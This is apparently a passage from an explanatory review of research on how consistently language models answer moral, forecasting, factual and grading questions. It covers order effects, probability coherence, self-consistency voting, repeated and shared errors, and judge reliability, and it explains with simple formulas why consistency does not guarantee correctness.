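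Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones, which is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok but not of GPT-5.2. The averaged ranking for GPT-5.2, the steadiest model, is identical to its ranking for the fourth set of cases in both orders, so that average was not purely an artefact. The agreement between models may also be weaker evidence about their values than it seems. People had rated the physical-care case as more serious than the loyalty case in every set, so a model that only recognised which wrong was more serious would rank them the same way.

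Averaging the two orders of a single pair balances out the preference for a position, but also averaging over different cases causes problems. A useful intermediate test would average only the two orders within each set and then look for a ranking, to show whether the models have stable priorities beneath their position bias.

### The same tests on people

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) applied the same three tests to 28 people. Everyone's choices were consistent with the weak and mixture tests, but the strict test described people poorly. People seem to have done much better than the models, which passed the weak test in 60% of choice sets and the mixture test in 22%.

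However, the two studies scored their subjects differently. Researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated choices, so a person passes unless the data clearly contradict the test. A model's probabilities are known exactly, so it can fail just because one of them is 49% instead of 51%. According to Wasson and colleagues, the human study also pooled answers across different cases, which could have hidden cycles in the same way as the averages above. The human result is therefore most comparable to the models' averaged result, where four of five passed both tests. People may still be more transitive than models, but these studies don't establish it.

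Other research has found both consistency and inconsistency in people's moral judgments. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, 2022) gave people 21 versions of a war dilemma about how many civilians to sacrifice, and concluded that their compromises met the standards of rational choice. But Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*, 2024) found in six studies with 719 participants that people's view of which of two actions is more moral can reverse between equivalent ways of asking. These findings are compatible, because a person's rankings can be transitive within one task and still differ in the next.

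### Whether a model should have one ranking

Wasson and colleagues cite Haas and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that a model with millions of users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. On that view, the model arguably shouldn't have a single moral ranking, so failing the strict test isn't a fault, and the mixture test is the relevant one. The models passed the mixture test less often than the weak test, so allowing them several rankings does little to excuse their inconsistency.

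The order effects are a fault on either view. Users with different values may need different answers, but whether the pony or the coach comes first has nothing to do with a user's values. A pluralist model would vary its answer with the person or the context, but give the same person the same answer in both orders. A model can also pass the mixture test without being pluralist. If it draws a ranking at random for each choice, a religious user may get a religious answer to one question and a secular answer to the next.

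Differences between sets are easier to defend, because the cases differ. Eating a pizza off a corpse and drunkenly propositioning everyone in a bar both count as violations of sanctity here, but a judge may reasonably find only one of them worse than cheating. Wasson and colleagues leave moral experts to decide whether such variation is desirable.

### Principles and verdicts

People also expect someone's judgments of specific cases to match their stated principles. A person who rates fairness as highly important but sees nothing wrong with copying a classmate's exam answers looks like a hypocrite. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of conflict in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which newer models have long since replaced. In each run, the model filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and rated how wrong 68 specific actions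 were, all in the same conversation. The researchers kept 189 valid runs from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude.

Within each part, the models' answers were about as consistent with each other as people's, except for Claude's on the questionnaire. The questionnaire scores explained 1% to 6% of the variation in GPT-4's verdicts and 4% to 10% in Claude's, depending on the type of wrong. Clifford and colleagues had found a clearly higher 17% to 38% for people on the same instruments, although people's professed principles still left most of the variation in their verdicts unexplained.

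The gap doesn't show that the models were hypocrites, because the human figures come from comparing different people, while the model figures come from repeated runs of one model. People who care more about loyalty tend to judge disloyalty more harshly, and a correlation picks this up. Repeated runs differ mostly by chance. Even a model with firm principles and verdicts that matched them perfectly would score near zero, because only noise would be left to correlate. Claude 2.1 came close to this extreme. When the questionnaire came first, it answered each of the 30 items the same way in every valid run, so its questionnaire scores couldn't predict differences in its verdicts.

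A better test would check whether a model most harshly condemns violations of the principles it rates highest. Even people might do poorly on it. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale argue that liberals and conservatives differ more in the principles they endorse than in how they compare concrete wrongs.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

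Studies that compare many models have more than noise to correlate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked each of 25 models 300 questions about its own habits, such as whether it refuses ambiguous requests or adds disclaimers. Earlier studies had used human personality tests, which may not describe how models differ. Contreras derived five traits from the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

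The models described themselves very consistently. Over 30 repetitions, their trait scores correlated at 0.965 or higher between runs. To compare these descriptions with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of 300 for the same traits.

| Trait | Correlation between self-description and people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 |
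| Boldness | 0.10 |
| Deference | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 |
| Average | 0.09 |

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Noise in people's ratings limits how high the correlations between self-descriptions and ratings could be. Contreras estimates that even perfect self-descriptions would have reached only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, but the observed average is far below that. With 25 models, the correlations for individual traits are uncertain, and the one for verbosity could plausibly be zero. The average is more certain, with an upper limit of 0.18.

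Some of the gap may come from the question format. Contreras also had the models describe the same habits through short scenarios with four possible responses, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements. The behaviour ratings also rest on only 20 prompts, which may not have brought out every habit.

People only acted as raters and did not answer this questionnaire about themselves, so there is no human gap to compare with the 0.09. In a matching study, people would describe how they usually write to others, and strangers would then rate their messages.

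### Probabilities that should add up

We can check answers about the future against each other before we know what happens. Suppose a model puts the chance that a bill will pass this year at 50% and, in a separate conversation, the chance that it won't at 60%. At least one figure must be wrong, because the two must add up to 100%.

Such a mistake could cost the model money if it bought bets at its own prices. Somebody could charge it 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happened.

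Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score for inconsistency. They imagined a market in which prices move as people trade and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee. For a probability p that something happens and a probability q that it doesn't, the score is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The score is 0 when p and q add up to 1. For the bill it is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing the check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057. The same error scores higher near certainty because a 1% chance means odds of 99 to 1 against, while the 11% implied by the 89% forecast means odds of only about 8 to 1 against.

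Other rules of probability also test consistency. An event can't be more likely than something it implies, so a model shouldn't rate a bill as more likely to pass by June than by December. The probability that A and B both happen must equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Using several rules makes the test harder to pass by accident. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies the rule about opposites but breaks the rule for joint events, because 50% times 50% is 25%.

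Paleka and colleagues report that in 2023 Fluri and colleagues had already found GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 inconsistent on such checks. For their own study, Paleka and colleagues generated sets of related questions from forecasting websites and news articles and asked the models each question separately. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed four of the ten checks.

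| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| A paraphrase gets the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no likelier than what it implies | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

o1-mini failed about as often on paraphrases as on opposites. Its main difficulty was therefore probably not with negation but with giving a stable estimate in the first place. For forecasts near 50%, random variation with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points would be enough to cause this many failures. The study didn't report how much the estimates varied when the question was identical, so we can't separate this noise from real conflicts. The rule about implied events produced fewer failures, perhaps because it only limits which probability may be higher. A model that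 gives 20% for June and 60% for December can be some way off on both and still pass.

Nobody gave these question sets to people, and the models date from 2024, so the failure rates don't show how people compare with current models. People would be easy to test, as long as the two questions in each pair were far enough apart that participants couldn't just subtract their first answer from 100.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to fix the inconsistencies. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini a question and a logically related one, then moved both forecasts to the nearest values that were consistent with each other. For the bill, this would give about 45% that it passes and 55% that it doesn't. The method made forecasts more consistent under the rule it enforced, but not reliably under the other rules.

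## What consistency shows about being right

If a model dates a battle to 1912 in one run and to 1915 in the next, the user knows without looking anything up that at least one answer is wrong. If it answers 1912 both times, the user learns much less, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as reliably as a right one.

### What inconsistency proves

On questions with one right answer, the flip rate sets a minimum for the error rate. Two runs can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. If a single run is wrong with probability e, the chance that at least one of two runs is wrong is at most 2e, so

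e ≥ D / 2

where D is the flip rate. The same holds when the second run uses a reworded prompt or a different order of options, with e as the average error rate of the two versions.

The actual error rate can be far above this minimum. In the study by Cicek and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's flip rate on business hypotheses was about 3% to 7%, which means its error rate was at least 1.5% to 3.5%. But the model was wrong all ten times on 13.9% of the hypotheses, and those errors added nothing to its flip rate.

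For moral questions, the bound holds only if the two answers can't both be acceptable. If there are correct moral answers, a judge who calls the same act wrong on Monday and permissible on Tuesday was mistaken on one of those days. But recommending a different patient for a kidney the second time may not be a mistake, because the two choices could be equally good.

Ratings on a scale have a similar limit. Suppose each rating is the sum of a stable part and a random error. The reliability R is the stable part's share of the variance, which a retest correlation estimates. Random error can't correlate with the truth, so

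correlation with the truth ≤ √R

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average retest correlation of 0.66, calculated across people rating the same dilemma. With that reliability, one rating could correlate at most 0.81 with something else about a person, such as what they would do in a real emergency. This doesn't limit how well people distinguish worse acts from less bad ones.

To apply the limit to moral accuracy, we need a reliability measured across cases, such as those Oliver and colleagues reported for chatbots rating 90 wrongs. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a reliability of 0.51, so its single ratings could correlate at most 0.71 with how wrong the acts really were. GPT-4's reliability was 0.77, which gives a limit of 0.88. Averaging five of Gemini's ratings of each act raises its limit to 0.92, because some random error cancels out.

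High reliability does not show that a judge is accurate, because a judge with a reliability of 1 could have a correlation of 1 with the truth, or of 0.

### Agreement as a warning sign

Consistent answers could be right more often than inconsistent ones, even though consistency doesn't prove that an answer is right. Many systems depend on this. The simplest method, which researchers call self-consistency, runs a model several times and takes the most common answer. Others use the amount of agreement to measure confidence, for example to decide which answers a person should check.

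Measuring the consistency of written answers requires first deciding which ones agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. The entropy formula given earlier for verdicts then applies to the groups, without the division by log K. A high value means that the model's answers differ in meaning, which is a reason to distrust them.

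*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small Apple model that runs on the user's device and found that agreement between repeated answers was the best low-compute warning of error. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement across five runs separated them better than any signal from a single run, on both trivia and school mathematics.

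The signal was much weaker on hard questions in a larger study. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected by running models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question. The questions came from the science test GPQA and a mathematics competition. The majority answer tended to be right more often when the runs agreed more. This held for every model and test, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

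The table shows how well agreement worked on GPQA. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its other figures.

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those questions | Majority wrong on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning before it answered | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, answering directly | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
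| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but it was no more accurate than the mini version. Agreement was also a weaker sign that its answers were right. A company that accepted every GPT-4.1 answer with at least 80% agreement would have accepted nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record which release of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the test with dated releases and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the mini version but equally accurate. A smaller check on 48 questions suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. Some of the errors may come from the test itself, because Ding suspects that a minority of GPQA questions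 are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orders for only 56% of questions, and the mini version's for 35%. Both versions picked option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Anyone using agreement as a measure of confidence should therefore shuffle the options between runs.

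Agreement is more dependable for deciding when to stop repeating a question. In a simulation, Ding stopped running each question once the answers had reached a consensus. This took 60% fewer runs and didn't change the error rate of the majority answers.

### When the usual answer is wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 70% of questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and each time it gets a given question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. The table shows what a majority vote over fifteen runs would achieve.

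| Questions | Right in one run | Right after the vote | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (70% of the total) | 90% | nearly 100% | 18% |
| Hard (30% of the total) | 20% | 0.4% | 32% |
| All | 69% | 70% | 22% |

Taking the most common answer raises accuracy by ten points on the easy questions and lowers it by almost twenty on the hard ones, so overall accuracy barely changes. The model still looks consistent, because on average 87% of its runs on a question give the same answer. If its errors on the hard questions were instead spread evenly over eight different wrong answers, each would appear 10% of the time and the right one 20%. With enough runs, the most common answer would then be right on nearly every question.

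*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" to mean that a model is less accurate on a question when it takes a vote over 64 runs than when it runs once. The study found backfires on 56.6% of GPQA questions for one small model and 65.7% for another, according to Althoubi (2026) in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The models' total scores needn't have fallen by nearly that much, because a drop from 5% to 0% counts the same as a drop from 45% to 0%, and large gains on other questions can make up for many small losses.

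Althoubi measured how often a model's errors repeat. For each question, the measure takes every pair of wrong answers and computes the share of pairs that match:

C = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the number of times each different wrong answer occurred. If six of eight runs are wrong, and four give the same wrong answer while the other two each give a different one, C is 12/30, or 0.4.

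Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 eight times per question on five tests, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, a model's wrong answers to a question matched one another more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Differences in training can't explain the increase, because each comparison used the same model. The increase also appeared when the comparison included only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode.

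Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were right, from 37% to 14% on average over the ten comparisons. In a wider comparison of eight models on the mathematics problems, a vote over eight runs removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned. Voting therefore still helps when models reason, but a user is less likely to notice a reasoning model's error by asking again.

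Althoubi tried giving more weight to the votes of runs in which the model seemed more confident, using seven methods across the eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote.

### Errors that repeat every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives at temperature zero and repeats, in meaning, in all fifteen further runs at temperature 0.5. They counted these errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from run to run, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be harder to find by repeating the question.

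Tan and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting errors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each score in the table is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
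| Probability the model gave to its own words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy failed almost by definition. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong. The other three methods also did worse, which is more informative because they don't measure agreement between runs. The classifier did much better than chance, so the models' internal activity still contained some sign of the error.

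Newer models also repeat errors, although the evidence is thin. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reran trivia questions three times after a first answer. A DeepSeek model repeated four of its nine errors in all three reruns, and a Claude Sonnet model repeated two of its eight. These counts are too small to give a reliable estimate of how often either model repeats its errors.

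A model can also apply a wrong idea consistently across different questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts in related prompts, then tested them on cases known to lead models into mistakes. The more consistent models made more of these mistakes than less consistent models with equal scores on a standard test of medical knowledge. This pattern appeared when comparing different models but not within any single model, so the study gives no reason to think that making a particular model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

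### Errors that models share

Asking a different model seems a better check than asking the same one again, just as another person's guess helps more than one's own second guess. How much the second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

On the October 2026 multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is demanding because the vote includes the weaker models, and someone without the answer key wouldn't know which model was best.

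At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper presents this as evidence of collective knowledge. But if each question had four options, fifteen random guesses would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% would not be evidence that the models share any knowledge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that this was more common among more accurate models. Some of the overlap has an obvious cause, such as one model being built from another. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

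Ding checked whether such matches could be coincidence. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same 14 of 46 GPQA questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. The models' preferences for particular letters would, on their own, have produced about five matches. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 had six matches out of twelve, which could be chance.

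Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama-3.1-70B also gave that answer every time on only 9.6%. Differences in method help explain the gap. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's repeated errors, including questions that Llama answered correctly. Tan and colleagues also required Llama to repeat the error in every run, and their questions had no list of options that could steer both models towards the same mistake.

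A second model can catch many errors that repetition misses. When Tan and colleagues had another model read each answer and added its internal activity to their classifier, the classifier's scores on repeated errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. But agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts a number on this for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. If n forecasters have the same mean squared error M, an average error of zero, and errors that correlate at ρ, then the mean squared error of their average forecast is

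E = M × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Averaging three forecasters reduces the squared error by 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by 53% if the correlation is 0.2. The gap between models and people may be smaller than it appears here, because part of the correlation comes from the events being forecast. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything make identical errors, even if neither has copied the other. A fair comparison would need people's forecasts for the same 568 questions.

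### Consistent judges and human ratings

When models grade text, there is often no answer key, so researchers compare the models' scores with people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and covered facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Nine people scored the same answers.

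| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given exactly the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

Llama's scores were more consistent, but they were further from the human scores on every measure. They varied so little when repeated that the limit described earlier would have allowed a correlation close to 1. Averaging the three scores couldn't help much, because there was hardly any random variation to remove.

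On factual questions, the correlation with people's grades was 0.59 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen. On mathematics, it was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. A teacher could not have told from either judge's repeat consistency that Llama's mathematics grades were almost unrelated to the quality of the answers.

The conclusion depends on trusting the human ratings, which agreed remarkably well for scores on a 100-point scale, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two raters. The ratings also don't show whether people were more consistent than the models, because each person scored an answer only once. The study shows that a consistent judge can be a bad one, but not how common this is among current models, because both of the models it used as judges are small and old.

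Some researchers estimate a judge's reliability without repeating anything or collecting correct answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that these estimates often describe the material instead of the judge. One of them, KR-20, was designed for exams made up of questions marked right or wrong. It measures how far the questions rank the students in the same order:

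KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − (p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_K(1 − p_K)) / s²]

Here K is the number of questions, p₁ to p_K are the shares of students who got each question right, and s² is the variance of the students' total scores. With a model judge, the texts replace the students and the lines of a marking checklist replace the questions.

Zhu wrote 210 short science answers so that the correct mark for every checklist line was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked them, and 180 of its replies were usable. It got 4.7% of the lines wrong, but the reliability (KR-20) of its marks was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for the correct marks. A perfect judge would therefore have looked just as mediocre by this measure. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

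Putting the KR-20 of 0.522 into the square-root formula gives a maximum correlation of 0.72 with the correct scores, but Claude's total scores correlated with them at 0.92. The formula needs a reliability that reflects the judge's own random errors, whereas KR-20 is low here mainly because different checklist lines test different things.

Zhu makes a related criticism of Choi and colleagues, who treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Their measure varies the prompt, so it partly reflects the judge's consistency, but it also falls when the texts are of similar quality. Their results fit the criticism. All seven models had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether a reply in a conversation was understandable, while most were well above 0.7 when judging whether it sounded natural. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even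 an excellent judge would have found little difference between them.

Choi and colleagues also found that models judging images could be highly reliable even when their scores matched human ratings poorly. For one measure of image quality, the models' estimates levelled off or fell as the human scores rose.

### Training a model to be steadier

An experiment from October 2026 shows why it is risky to treat consistency as a substitute for correctness, even on moral questions, which rarely have an answer key or a single accepted human score. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue better about moral dilemmas and tested whether its judgments improved.

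The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the preferred argument changed with the order. Training then made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners.

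The table compares the model before and after training. The order test used ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice. The next three rows come from ELEPHANT's advice posts, and the last row comes from a test in which the model picks a fable's moral from five options.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
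| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the order flips fell by more than half. The model's advice also became more direct, and its arguments about the training dilemmas used "must" and "should" far more often as training went on. A user would probably find the trained model more convincing, although it sided with the narrator of a one-sided story about as often as before and was slightly worse at understanding fables.

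If each dilemma had one right answer, the flip rate in the swap test would imply an average error rate of at least 7.2% before training and at least 3.3% afterwards. Training lowered this minimum, but not necessarily the actual error rate.

Even the gain in consistency was narrow. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues asked the model which of two human-written arguments was better, swapping the order of the arguments changed its answer 29.9% of the time before training and 38.5% afterwards. Training hardly changed how often it matched people's preferences, which was about 82% of the time on the pairs for which both versions of the model gave a clear answer.

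Adding four worked examples, chosen for the purpose, to the untrained model's prompt reduced the order flips on dilemmas even further, to 2.1%. The model also sided with the narrator less often, in 26.8% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0%. Arbitrary examples cut the flips to 4.3% without reducing how often the model sided with the narrator. A low order-flip rate is evidently easy to produce, and the methods that produce it have quite different effects on a model's other judgments.

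The experiment has several limits. It used one small model and trained each version only once, though two variants of the training gave the same general pattern. The tests ran at temperature 0.7, so some of the original flips were probably noise. A more decisive model would flip less often even if it still favoured one position. The trained model scored its own acceptance of framing. A larger model's scores also showed an increase, but the two sets of scores often differed on individual replies.

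The other measures are also imperfect tests of moral judgment. A model may side with both narrators because it is generally lenient or because a retelling is faulty, and picking a fable's moral partly tests reading comprehension. The results therefore don't establish that the trained model judged worse overall, but they show that one kind of consistency can improve a great deal without any sign of better judgment elsewhere. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that consistency checks would hide this problem.

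### A steady bias at scale

A teacher who marks too generously affects a few hundred students a year. Suppose a thousand teachers share the marking of a national exam equally, and each has their own bias, typically about 5 points up or down. Their biases mostly cancel out, so the national average will typically be off by less than 0.2 points. If a single model with a bias of 5 points marks every paper, the average is off by 5 points.

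The consequences are worse when the bias affects only some people. In an invented example, qualified applicants each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' mistakes are unrelated, all ten reject about one qualified applicant in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it always makes the same mistakes, they all reject one in five. Using different models would help, but not as much as if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models' mistakes overlapped substantially in its résumé data as well as on its test questions.

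These calculations show what could happen, but none of the studies above followed a model's mistakes across its actual users. People word their questions differently, and the wording affects a model's answers, so even a steady bias won't produce the same verdict for everyone. People's biases also aren't independent of one another. For example, teachers who trained at the same college or share a prejudice will make some of the same mistakes.

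On the other hand, a steady bias is easier to find and correct than noise. Somebody can estimate the bias by checking a few hundred of a model's verdicts against reliable answers, then apply the same correction to every later case. In Zhu's study, Claude credited answers with points they hadn't made 10.4% of the time, but missed a point they had made only 0.1% of the time. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five lines would be an obvious place to start. Noise can't be corrected this way, and reducing it requires more judgments of every case.

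How much a correction helps depends on the kind of bias. Subtracting 23 points from all of Llama's scores in Tiwari's study would make its average match people's, but the correlation would still be 0.275 because Llama would still rank the answers badly. Correcting the ranking would require knowing which features of an answer distort its scores.

Swapping the options or having the other party tell the story can expose some moral biases without an answer key. These tests can't detect a bias that stays the same across all versions, such as being too harsh about lying. Detecting that kind of bias requires comparing the model's verdicts with careful human judgments, and people may disagree about whether the model is biased.
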